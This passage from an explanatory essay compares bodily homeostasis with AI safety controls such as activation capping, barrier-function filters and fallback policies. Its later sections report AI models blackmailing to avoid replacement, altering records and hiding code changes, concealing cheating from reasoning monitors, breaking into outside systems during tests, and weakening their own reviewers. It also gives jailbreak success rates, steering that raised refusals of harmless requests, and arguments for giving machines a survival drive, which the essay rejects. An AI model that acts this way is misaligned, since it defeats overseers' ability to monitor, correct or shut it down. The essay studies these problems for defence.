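| Constant push of 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Set-point of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Floor of 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Move to 7 if below 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Reflect if below 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

A floor makes the smallest change that satisfies the limit. The other two one-sided methods leave a margin above the limit but make sudden jumps or large swings. Reflection turns the lowest starting projection into the highest.

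Herbster and colleagues tested the constant push and the two selective methods on models instructed to be dishonest or dismissive. In one scenario, the model had missed a security flaw while reviewing code and was instructed to deflect questions about it. All three methods made Llama 3.3 70B substantially more honest and compassionate. The constant push damaged the model's general abilities the most and led to much more repetition in long conversations. Reflection preserved those abilities best, and moving to a target was nearly as good.

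This agrees with Anthropic's reason for preferring a cap, which was that constantly steering a model risks harming its capabilities. The optimised push that worked best against cheating shows that this risk can sometimes be avoided. According to *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the usable strength of a push depends on the behaviour, the direction, the layer and the model. A designer therefore can't assume that a gain that worked in one setting will work in another. A floor makes choosing the strength easier because the measurement determines the size of each correction, but someone still has to choose the floor.

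### The five questions, and use in deployed models

| | Activation capping | PID steering |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The current projection on the Assistant Axis | The average gap between two sets of example prompts |
| Who sets the reference | Researchers, from the projections of earlier replies | Researchers, by choosing the desirable examples |
| What makes the correction | An addition along the axis, equal to the shortfall | Stored vectors, added at each layer |
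| How fast it acts | While the model computes each token | While the model computes each token, but with a correction fixed in advance |
| What happens past the limit | The projection returns to the floor and the model keeps writing | There is no limit, and the correction stays the same however large the error |

Both methods act faster than the earlier regulators on a language model because they influence a token before the model chooses it. This helps with Wiener's problem of corrections that come too late. But neither method can stop the model or ask a person for help, so if the correction isn't enough, the model still produces the harmful text.

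There is little public evidence that deployed products use these methods. Lu and colleagues describe putting capping into production as an open challenge, and they tested no frontier models or models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic released a public demonstration that lets people compare a standard model with a capped one, but presents it as research. Companies do already measure activations in production. Meek and colleagues, citing work on Google's Gemini models, report that simple classifiers read activations to detect misuse such as cybercrime. Such a classifier is only the sensor of a regulator, and the developer still has to decide what happens when it detects misuse.

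## Filters that keep a language model's output inside a safe set

Engineers who build robots and driver-assistance systems have a standard way to turn a measurement, such as a classifier's score, into a correction, called a safety filter. It acts only to stop a system from leaving a safe set, the engineers' version of a safe operating envelope, whereas a thermostat keeps pulling a room back to one temperature.

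A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) traces the mathematical conditions for this back to Nagumo. The modern tool for enforcing them is the barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys barrier functions and their uses in robotics.

### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

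A barrier function h gives every state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a car approaching a wall, h could be the distance to the wall. A filter that waited until h reached zero would act too late, so the barrier rule limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens near the edge. For a system that moves in steps, the rule is:

h(next) ≥ γ · h(now)

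Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If h is 0.5 and may lose at most a fifth of its value per step, γ is 0.8 and the next value must be at least 0.4. The two values after that must be at least 0.32 and 0.256. After ten steps h could be as low as 0.054, but it can never reach zero.

| γ | Lowest next value from 0.5 | From 0.1 | From −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
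| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

If γ is 0, the rule lets the system reach the edge of the safe set in one step, and if γ is 1, the rule never lets it get closer to the edge than it is now. The last column shows a system that is already outside the safe set, which must move back towards it unless γ is 1.

The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. If the car is 10 metres from the wall and γ is 0.8, it may move at most 2 metres closer in the next step. The filter leaves a driver's request for 1.5 metres unchanged and cuts a request for 4 metres to 2. Formally, it picks the permitted action with the smallest squared difference from the proposed one.

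### What the guarantee assumes

If h starts above zero and keeps at least 80% of its value at each step, it stays above zero, so the car never hits the wall. This holds only if an action that satisfies the rule is always available. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from the wall, the rule limits its next step to 2 metres, but the car can't brake hard enough to stay within that limit. A usable barrier for this car has to account for its speed as well as its distance from the wall.

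The filter also needs to predict correctly what each action will do. Suppose the road slopes, so the car rolls an extra half metre towards the wall at every step, but the filter's model leaves this out. If the driver always goes as far forward as the filter allows, the distance falls from 10 metres to 7.5, then 5.5, then 3.9, and the car hits the wall on the eighth step.

An engineer can fix this by subtracting the largest expected disturbance from every permitted movement. The car may then advance by half a metre less than a fifth of its distance from the wall, and within 2.5 metres of the wall it has to back away. But the engineer has to know how large the disturbance can be. The integral correction in the opening section can cancel a constant push of any size without anyone measuring it, although the variable strays from its set-point in the meantime.

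### Filtering one token at a time

Researchers began applying barrier functions to language models in 2024. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) places this work among methods that act while a model runs and need no further training. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) compared a growing text to a moving car and undesirable text to an obstacle.

The filter sits between the language model and the program that picks each token. It adds a candidate token to the text so far, uses a classifier to calculate h for the result, and blocks the token if h would fall too fast. It then scales up the probabilities of the permitted tokens so they add up to 1.

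Suppose h is 0.5, γ is 0.8, and three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Adding the first token would change h to 0.3, the second to 0.45, and the third to 0.6. The filter blocks the first token because 0.3 is below γh, which is 0.4, and raises the probabilities of the other two to 60% and 40%. The first token would have kept the text inside the safe set, but moved it too fast towards the edge. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) proves that this rescaling is the smallest change that obeys the rule, as measured by KL divergence. The KL divergence in this example is 0.69 nats.

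In a 2024 experiment, the researchers tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, with the goal of producing positive text. A sentiment classifier scored each text as positive, neutral or negative, and h was the positive score minus the larger of the other two. The model continued the sentence "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but" 100 times. A plain blocklist, which is the same filter with γ at 0, blocked an average of 210 tokens per text. The barrier filter blocked 138 with γ at 0.2 and 162 with γ at 0.7. The blocklist probably blocked more because it let the text stay near the edge of the safe set, where more of the next tokens would cross it.

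The 2025 experiment makes this advantage look less certain. It used the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts, chosen because they started positive but the unfiltered model's continuations were not positive. GPT-5-mini rated the results from 0 to 1.

| γ | Tokens blocked per text | Naturalness | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 |
| 0 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 |
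| 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 |
| 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 |
| 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 |

Every filter made the text more positive. Changing γ between 0 and 0.8 made little difference to positivity and had no consistent effect on the number of blocked tokens. With γ at 1, each token had to leave the text at least as positive as before, and one result ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa".

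The filter guarantees only that the classifier scores the text as safe, and the classifier can be wrong. The 2024 blocklist let through a continuation containing the sentence "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." Miyaoka and Inoue also note that their classifier was trained on complete texts and may misjudge unfinished ones. A filter that checks every token might block "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" at "clumsy".

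To reduce this problem, they had the model write several three-token continuations and applied the rule only to the end of each. With two candidates per step, this version produced no texts that counted as non-positive, compared with 30% for a method that chose the better of two candidates. If the same classifier judged the results, the zero follows from the filter's design and isn't independent evidence.

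Later filters address other weaknesses. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) sets a proven limit on how often a filter intervenes unnecessarily. *RBCBF* treats a violation as risk that has built up over many tokens, so it returns to an earlier point in the text and applies barrier control from there. Going back works only while the text is still a draft, because rewriting it can't unsend a message or restore a deleted file.

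### Barriers on a model's activations

A token filter must run a classifier on many candidate texts. Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, instead studied a filter that acts inside the model. It continuously adjusts the first token's activations as they pass through the layers, which affects the last token through attention. They prove that in an idealised model, for almost any choice of weights, this gives enough control to keep a toxicity score below a threshold, provided there is always some direction in which the score changes. Their result helps answer whether a permitted action exists, but it assumes unlimited control over the first token, and they do not design the controller.

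*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, February 2026) presents BarrierSteer, a method that puts barriers on the activations of real models. The researchers collected safe and unsafe replies from a model, recorded the activations at layer 20 for every token, and trained small neural networks to tell the two groups apart. Each network serves as a barrier function that is positive for activations it classifies as safe.

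The training labels apply to whole replies, so even the harmless opening words of a dangerous answer are labeled unsafe. This makes the labels less precise, but it could also help the barrier detect a dangerous answer before the dangerous part begins.

When the activations cross to the unsafe side, BarrierSteer makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier rule. The rule then sets a minimum speed of return, as in the last column of the first table. At the standard strength of 0.01, the barrier's value must recover by at least about 1% of its shortfall per token, and at a strength of 1 it must recover fully in one step. BarrierSteer therefore works much like activation capping, but with a curved boundary learned from examples instead of a floor along one direction.

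The researchers tested four models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using 320 behaviours for training and 80 others for testing. Nine attack methods supplied prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They used a tenth, which adapts to the defence it faces, only for testing. The table shows how often attacks succeeded without and with BarrierSteer, and how often the models refused harmless requests.

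| Model | Nine known attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

A separate classifier judged the text of the replies, so these results show a change in behaviour as well as in activations. The adaptive attack is a harder test because the barriers were trained only on replies to the other nine attacks. On Gemma it still succeeded more than half the time, and its success rate varied widely between runs.

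General knowledge scores stayed within two points of the original for all four models. In Tran and colleagues' own results, however, Qwen's school mathematics score fell from 24.9% to 13.0% with BarrierSteer, which contradicts their claim that the method preserved this ability. Several other steering methods they tested lowered Qwen's score by a similar amount.

Raising the steering strength from 0.01 to 1 made Qwen safer but much less useful. The adaptive attack's success rate fell from 24.8% to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless requests, and its general knowledge score fell from 55.7 to 37.8.

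Designers can also train a separate barrier for each kind of harm and combine them with a smooth version of the minimum:

B = −(1/κ) · ln(Σ e^(−κ·b))

Here the sum runs over the barriers b, and κ controls the smoothing. If two barriers are 0.3 and 0.5 and κ is 10, B is 0.287, slightly below the smaller one. B is never above the smallest barrier, so keeping B positive keeps all of them positive. The researchers trained barriers for 14 categories of risk using WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful prompts. Qwen's rate of harmful replies fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14 combined.

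Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property. It covers activations and offers no strict worst-case guarantee for text. The adaptive attack shows how much the condition on the barriers matters, because an attacker needs only a harmful reply whose activations the barrier classifies as safe. Unlike the slope in the car example, an attacker searches for whatever the barrier's model leaves out.

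### Keeping a distance from the edge

An ordinary barrier function lets a system come as close to the edge as it likes, provided it slows down. Any error in the classifier could then put it on the wrong side. In October 2026, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, extended the method of Silvestre and colleagues to keep a minimum distance from the edge. They use a Barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as the system approaches that distance:

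V = ln(h/(h − ε))

Here ε is the minimum distance. If ε is 0.1, the penalty is 0.22 when h is 0.5, 1.1 when h is 0.15, and 4.6 when h is 0.101. The filter also has a target distance, 0.3 in the researchers' tests, and raises h back to the target whenever h falls below it. With their settings, h must rise at a rate of at least 0.12 when it is 0.2, but may fall at a rate of up to 0.28 when it is 0.4. The target therefore acts as a set-point only when h is below it.

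Singh and colleagues simulated the filter on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with two tokens and one attention head. In 150 trials for each filter, with no disturbance, the system never crossed the edge of the safe set under either the new filter or an ordinary barrier filter. The median closest approach to the edge was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the ordinary one. But the new filter's corrections were 56 times as large on average, and in 1.3% of its trials the system came closer to the edge than the filter's minimum distance. The proof assumes a filter that acts continuously, while the simulation ran in small steps. The researchers consider this a plausible cause of the breaches but haven't confirmed it.

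They then added a disturbance designed to do as much harm as possible. At a strength of 0.1, the system crossed the edge in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one. At 0.2, the figures were 65% and 78%, so the extra distance gave only limited protection. The researchers make no claim about deployed language models, which pick tokens one at a time and have a fixed number of layers.

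### When stopping is not safe

Blocking a bad sentence usually leaves a user no worse off, but an agent that is driving a car towards an obstacle can't make the car safe by refusing to answer. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) designed ReGuard, a filter that can take over from an agent and steer back to safety. When a monitor predicts that an action will lead to harm later, a fallback policy supplies a different one.

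Pandya and colleagues define failure by its consequences, such as a collision or an overspent budget, and measure how far the agent is from it. They then define the value of a state as the closest the agent will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it from then on:

value = max over policies (min over time (distance from failure))

A state is safe if this value is at least zero. Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of $50 and a cart worth $80, and can remove two more items before checkout. The two most expensive items cost $20 and $15. If it removes both, it finishes $5 under budget, so the cart is still safe. If it first removes an item worth $4, the best it can do is finish $6 over. The agent hasn't checked out yet, but failure is now certain, and a filter that checks only one step ahead would miss it.

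The researchers used simulators to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, to act as both monitor and fallback policy. In the driving test, the model took a text description of the car's position and nearby obstacles as input and steered left, right or straight ahead. The table shows the results when each controller drove the whole way.

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
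|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Controller trained on a language model's judgements of its actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The GPT models were not trained on this task, so the comparison favours ReGuard, and newer models might do better. The controller in the third row was trained, but by a different method from ReGuard's, in which a language model judged whether each action would keep the car safe. When the controller with exact positions supplied the training signal instead, a controller trained by the same method reached the goal safely 81.9% of the time, which suggests that the language model's poor judgements had lowered the success rate. However, ReGuard's monitor detected only 56% of the cases in which ReGuard's own fallback policy was going to fail.

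ReGuard also protected other models, taking over only when its monitor predicted failure. The researchers compared it with a monitor that could only stop the car. That monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, and the car reached its goal no more often than without protection. Adding a fallback policy didn't help much. The monitor had been trained to recognise actions that cause an immediate crash, so it often intervened too late to prevent one.

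In the shopping test, ReGuard kept the cart within a $50 budget in seven of eight cases, compared with five for the same small model without the training. GPT-4o also stayed within the budget in seven.

In the third test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, played by another language model. Its advice cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to urgent warnings, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so the test measured how well the model could persuade a driver, not how well it could find a safe route.

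Training a filter like this requires a simulator that shows when harm occurs, and many of the tasks people give agents have no reliable simulator. Pandya and colleagues also trained each filter for one fixed definition of failure, so a user with a different budget or different worries might need a new filter.

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, treat safety and progress as separate properties to prove, because the program that runs an agent can stay safe indefinitely by stalling. For controlling machines, Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend giving a language model only slow decisions, such as choosing targets, and leaving fast control to a conventional controller with proven guarantees. They call the lack of formal stability proofs for such combined systems the field's central open problem.

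### Cannon's ranges and predicted violations

Cannon's account of blood sugar resembles these filters more than it resembles a thermostat. Glucose can vary within its common range without any special response, just as a car far from a wall can move freely. Cannon's "margin of safety" below that range is like the buffer in the Barrier Lyapunov filter.

A filter differs from Cannon's scheme mainly in timing. In Cannon's scheme, a response starts after the level has moved, whereas a filter acts when it predicts a violation, even if the variable is still well inside its limits. The body's feedforward responses also come early, but they depend on a learned or inherited cue, such as the smell of food.

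A filter can make its prediction because the model proposes an action before anything happens, whereas the pancreas has no proposal to inspect. Zhong and Zhu, who cite Cannon, Ashby and Wiener as forerunners, prove that inspecting the proposal first never makes a safe response harder to find, and sometimes makes it possible to find one when it otherwise wouldn't be. A filter still can't detect a disturbance that occurs after it has approved the action, such as a tool failing halfway through a task.

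The body's defences are also more independent of each other than BarrierSteer's, since the liver, muscles and kidneys each affect blood sugar in a different way. BarrierSteer's 14 barriers all use activations from the same layer, so an attack that disguises those activations could get past all of them.

### The five questions for safety filters

| | CBF-LLM | BarrierSteer | ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
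| What it measures | A classifier's score for the text with each candidate token added | Learned scores for the activations at one layer | The predicted closest approach to failure |
| Who sets the reference | Researchers, who choose the classifier and γ | Researchers, through labelled examples | Researchers, who define failure |
| What makes the correction | Blocking tokens and rescaling the rest | The smallest change to the activations that satisfies the rule | An action from the fallback policy |
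| How fast it acts | Before the program picks each token | While the model computes each token | Before each action |
| What happens past the limit | Only tokens that reduce the violation can pass, if γ is below 1 | The correction moves the activations back towards the safe side | The fallback policy keeps trying, but recovery may be impossible |

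## Where bodily set-points fail to match learned objectives

The five questions from the opening section show how differently the seven regulators work:

| Regulator | What it measures | Who sets the reference | What makes the correction | How fast it acts | What happens past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | Glucose in the blood | Evolution | Liver, muscles and fat tissue | Minutes to hours | Serious symptoms, then death |
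| Reaching for a glass | Distance between hand and glass | The person reaching | Muscles | A fraction of a second | The water spills |
| Ashby's homeostat | Angles of four magnets | Ashby | Coils, then switches | Coils continuously, switches at intervals | The switches change the wiring |
| Homeostatic learning agent | Its own internal state | The designer, through the reward | Learned actions | At every step, after long training | It loses reward and usually carries on |
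| KL controller | Distance from the starting model | Researchers | A stronger or weaker penalty | At most 2% per update | Training continues |
| Activation capping | Projection on the Assistant Axis | Researchers, from earlier replies | An addition to the activations | While the model computes each token | The projection returns to the floor |
| Token filter | A classifier's score for the text | Researchers | Blocking tokens | Before each token | Only tokens that reduce the violation can pass |

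Blood sugar is the only case where nobody chose the reference value, and the only one where failure can kill the body doing the regulating. Both differences limit what AI designers can borrow from physiology. Other differences appear when a regulator must deal with hostile users, very fast machines or groups of agents.

### Who bears the cost of a bad limit

An animal whose body lets its blood sugar fall too far is less likely to survive and breed. Over many generations, this weeds out bad limits without anyone needing to know what a good one is. No such process corrects an AI system's limits. A researcher chooses a limit or calculates one from example data, and if it is wrong, the system keeps running while other people suffer the consequences.

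For example, the floor in activation capping was above the model's normal state in all 30 of the other languages that Yoo and colleagues tested. An animal whose normal blood sugar lay outside its safe range would not live long. The model showed no sign of the problem, and a second group of researchers found it only because they looked for it.

Evolved limits also have faults. They suit the conditions in which an animal's ancestors lived, so an appetite that helped people through food shortages can make them ill where food is plentiful. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, argue that evolution also built strong constraints on behaviour into the human brain, because people have to live in societies, and that researchers might transfer these constraints to AI. They want to copy the brain selectively, since it is also capable of warfare and prejudice. They describe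 many existing proposals as embryonic.

Designers can replace a bad limit much faster than evolution can, even in a day if someone notices the problem. To find bad limits, they have to test the system in every language and setting where people will use it. Testers also need to know what each limit is supposed to protect, which they can't learn from biology.

### Glucose and its proxies

Beta cells in the pancreas take in glucose and break it down, which triggers the release of insulin. Normally, their measure of glucose can't change unless the glucose level does. A toxicity classifier instead responds to word patterns associated with toxicity in its training examples, so a writer can change those patterns while the text stays toxic.

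Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Mineault and colleagues equate it with reward hacking. The problem gets worse the harder someone searches for a high score.

Suppose a program scores answers, and each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error. Quality and error each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One answer in 1,000 is an exception: it exploits a flaw in the program and scores 10, although its quality is 0. A developer generates a set of answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

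| Answers generated | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Average score of the chosen answer | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Going from 10 answers to 100 improves quality because the highest-scoring answer is still usually a good one. With 1,000 answers, there is usually an exploit, and it gets the highest score. The scoring program is the same in every row. Training a model to earn reward is also a search for high scores, which helps explain why true quality rose and then fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

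Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes a similar problem in practice. When one AI reviews another's work, its rating is sometimes a poor measure of actual progress, partly because agents that cheat and exaggerate their results get less done. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that an agent had accomplished something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer's instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for.

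Bodies rely on proxies too. The urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, not oxygen. This usually works well because carbon dioxide normally rises as oxygen falls. But a swimmer who breathes hard before a dive flushes out carbon dioxide, and can pass out from lack of oxygen before feeling a strong need to surface.

Engineers can make a proxy harder to exploit by adding a second one with different flaws. Suppose the developer in the example uses two scoring programs and takes the lower score. An answer now has to exploit both flaws to win. If the flaws are unrelated, only one answer in a million does so, and the chance of finding one among 1,000 answers falls from 63% to 0.1%. If both programs learned from the same data, they may share a flaw, and the second program then adds little protection.

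### An objective without a dial

A thermostat has a dial that shows its target, but a trained language model may have nothing equivalent. The reward that shaped the model was outside it, and many different internal arrangements can earn the same reward.

Suppose every harmful request in a model's training happens to mention a weapon, and no harmless request does. A model that refuses harmful requests and a model that refuses any mention of weapons would behave identically in training and earn the same reward. They would differ only after training, when someone asked how to poison a neighbour or wanted help with an essay on medieval swords.

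*Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, an online essay accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it made little sense in mid-2025 to speak of a model's preferences. It suggests that something like a "giant context-dependent tangle of mechanisms" drove the models of that time. If so, a designer who wanted to read or adjust a model's objective would have no single quantity to measure.

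Evidence from 2026 is divided on how well training can instil an objective that holds in new situations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of Anthropic's research plans from December, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI also warns that models that appear aligned in training and internal tests may not be reliably aligned in real use.

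Kutasov and colleagues were more successful in *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026. They trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them in situations very different from the training. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in one set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

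These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over, and their failed attempt is an example of the problem Lindsey describes. A developer who looked only at the test score would have wrongly concluded that the narrow training worked. Their results come from older models and a limited set of tests, while Lindsey's statement is a general judgement. Together they support training a model on reasons as well as examples, but they don't justify assuming that the result will hold everywhere.

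Two studies of training on documents reached different results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles they should follow, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour by agents. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model had trained on reasoning. In more realistic tests, documents about aligned AI and documents about misaligned AI produced much the same results.

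The studies may disagree because they used different documents and different later training. Li and colleagues' documents discussed the same principles that the later training was meant to teach, so they could influence what the model learned from it. Such documents may have much less influence on what a model learns from training on reasoning problems.

Physiology offers the best reply to this difficulty. If body temperature is a balance point between many loops, as Romanovsky thinks, a body can regulate itself reliably without a set-point, and perhaps a model can too. But physiologists know from long observation how a healthy body responds to cold, hunger and infection. Developers have had much less time to observe each new model, and they keep changing it.

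Engineers might also be able to measure a tangle of learned objectives without first reducing it to one number. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model, and used them to detect harmful text and steer behaviour. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. The study also found that most of the methods it tested for removing hazardous knowledge from a model appeared to hide it instead, so a model can pass a behavioural test while keeping the knowledge the test was meant to rule out.

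### Giving a machine something to lose

When someone's blood sugar drops, they feel hungry, shaky and anxious, which pushes them to eat. A language model that breaks a limit loses nothing it needs to keep running. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes Claude expressing distress when it gets stuck or when users badger it to behave unethically. Whether a model feels anything is an open question, but this distress doesn't work as hunger does, because the model will run just as well if the distress isn't relieved.

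In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building intelligent machines that have something to lose, with self-preservation as their overarching goal. They suggested making robots from soft materials with many sensors, so that each robot would have to keep its body in working order. The state of that body would give the robot something like feelings, which it could use to judge its actions.

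This could make a robot more careful in situations its designers had not foreseen, because a mistake would damage it. But the robot would be protecting itself, when people need it to protect them. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether simulated agents with their own needs would help one another.

In the simplest version, one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner, which can only wait. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, and it stays there until it eats. Drive is about 3.0 at low energy and 0.05 at high energy. The run restarts if either agent stays at low energy for ten steps.

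In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an agent that counted only its own drive rarely shared food, because passing food away never lowers that drive. Letting it see its partner's energy made no difference. It shared reliably only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own, so that feeding a hungry partner cut the total by about 1.5. An agent that had this combined drive and could also see the partner's energy learned to pass food mainly when the partner was hungry. Agents that could move around showed the same pattern, and one fetched food for another that was too weak to move.

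The agents' needs produced helpful behaviour only when they were linked, and the researchers chose the link and its strength. They also tested agents that had to infer a partner's state from its outward expressions, but those agents assumed that their partners expressed their states the same way they did. A machine can't assume this about a person. If it aimed to reduce the distress people displayed, it would be pursuing another proxy.

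A stake in survival would also make a machine harder to switch off. A regulator opposes whatever pushes its variable out of range, so a machine that regulates its own survival has a reason to resist shutdown. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) accepts something like this as unavoidable in general intelligence, arguing that an agent without a sense of self-preservation could not succeed in a complex and dangerous world. Minai also argues that people can't expect near-total control over an agent that has one, and could at most hope for behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time. Current language models are evidence against the first claim, since they complete long and difficult tasks with no bodily need to survive.

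But leaving out the survival drive does not guarantee an easy shutdown. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) gave models harmless business goals and access to a fictional company's email. Models from all the developers tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when that was the only way to achieve their goals or avoid replacement. A later study on Anthropic's alignment blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The tests still show that a goal can give an agent a reason to stay on even if nobody designed it to value survival.

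Adding a survival drive therefore looks like a mistake in a system that people need to be able to stop. The system's reason to keep running now depends on its task, and a survival drive would make that reason permanent. The added caution would mainly protect the machine. Designers who want an agent to care about people would do better to work on the link to other people's needs, although an agent with only that link would still have some reason to keep running so that it could help.

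### Disturbances that adapt

A person who wants a forbidden answer can keep rewording the request until a filter lets it through, whereas winter doesn't get colder when an animal grows a thicker coat. This is why the adaptive attack on BarrierSteer did much better than the attacks BarrierSteer had been trained to resist.

Bodies do face opponents that adapt, because bacteria and viruses evolve. Animals survive them with an immune system that learns to recognise new invaders and remembers old ones. Developers can similarly collect new attacks and retrain their filters. But a filter's success rate against last month's attacks is a poor guide to its success against next month's, so developers can never set a threshold and leave it.

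A capable agent can also change the measurement itself. An agent that can write files may be able to write to the logs its supervisor reads. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog found agents in simulated workplaces altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Redwood Research notes that when agents launch their own reviewers, the instructions they write sometimes lead to much less critical reviews. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the evaluator METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

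Training can make this worse if the reward depends on the sensor's reading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, models under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

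Engineers can move the sensor out of the agent's reach by keeping logs that the agent can't edit, writing the reviewers' instructions themselves, and leaving at least one monitor out of training. Lindsey also wants to monitor a model's internal activations, because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Activations may be harder for a model to disguise than text, but a developer who trained against an activation monitor would risk the same result that Baker and colleagues got.

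### Harm in a single act

Negative feedback corrects an error only after it occurs, and Wiener warned that the correction may come after the damage. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and taking down such a package doesn't delete any copies people have already downloaded.

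An agent that acts often can cause irreversible harm even if its error rate is very low. Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing irreversible harm and the agent takes 1,000 actions a day. The chance of at least one such harm is about 10% in a day and 63% in ten days. A filter that catches nine out of ten harmful actions cuts these chances to about 1% and 10%. A regulator that responds to the average harm per day can reduce the number of later harms, but it can't undo the first.

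Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, treat too little reaction time as a form of insufficient variety, because a regulator needs time to use the responses it has. Giving it more time is therefore a safety measure. For example, a payment system can hold a transfer for an hour before sending it, and a program can move a file to a recycling bin instead of deleting it, so that feedback can correct a mistake before it becomes irreversible.

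Homeostasis can't reverse sudden harm either, such as injuries from a fall. Animals survive such dangers because fear of heights helps them avoid falls and strong bones reduce the injury when they do fall. Checks on an agent's proposed actions and limits on its permissions are also meant to prevent or reduce harm before it needs correcting. These safeguards make the agent slower and less useful, so engineers have to decide which actions are dangerous enough to justify them.

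### Agents that copy one another's cheating

When blood sugar rises, the pancreas, liver and muscles all help bring it down. In a group of AI agents, one agent's deviation may instead make the others deviate too. Vaid studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents.

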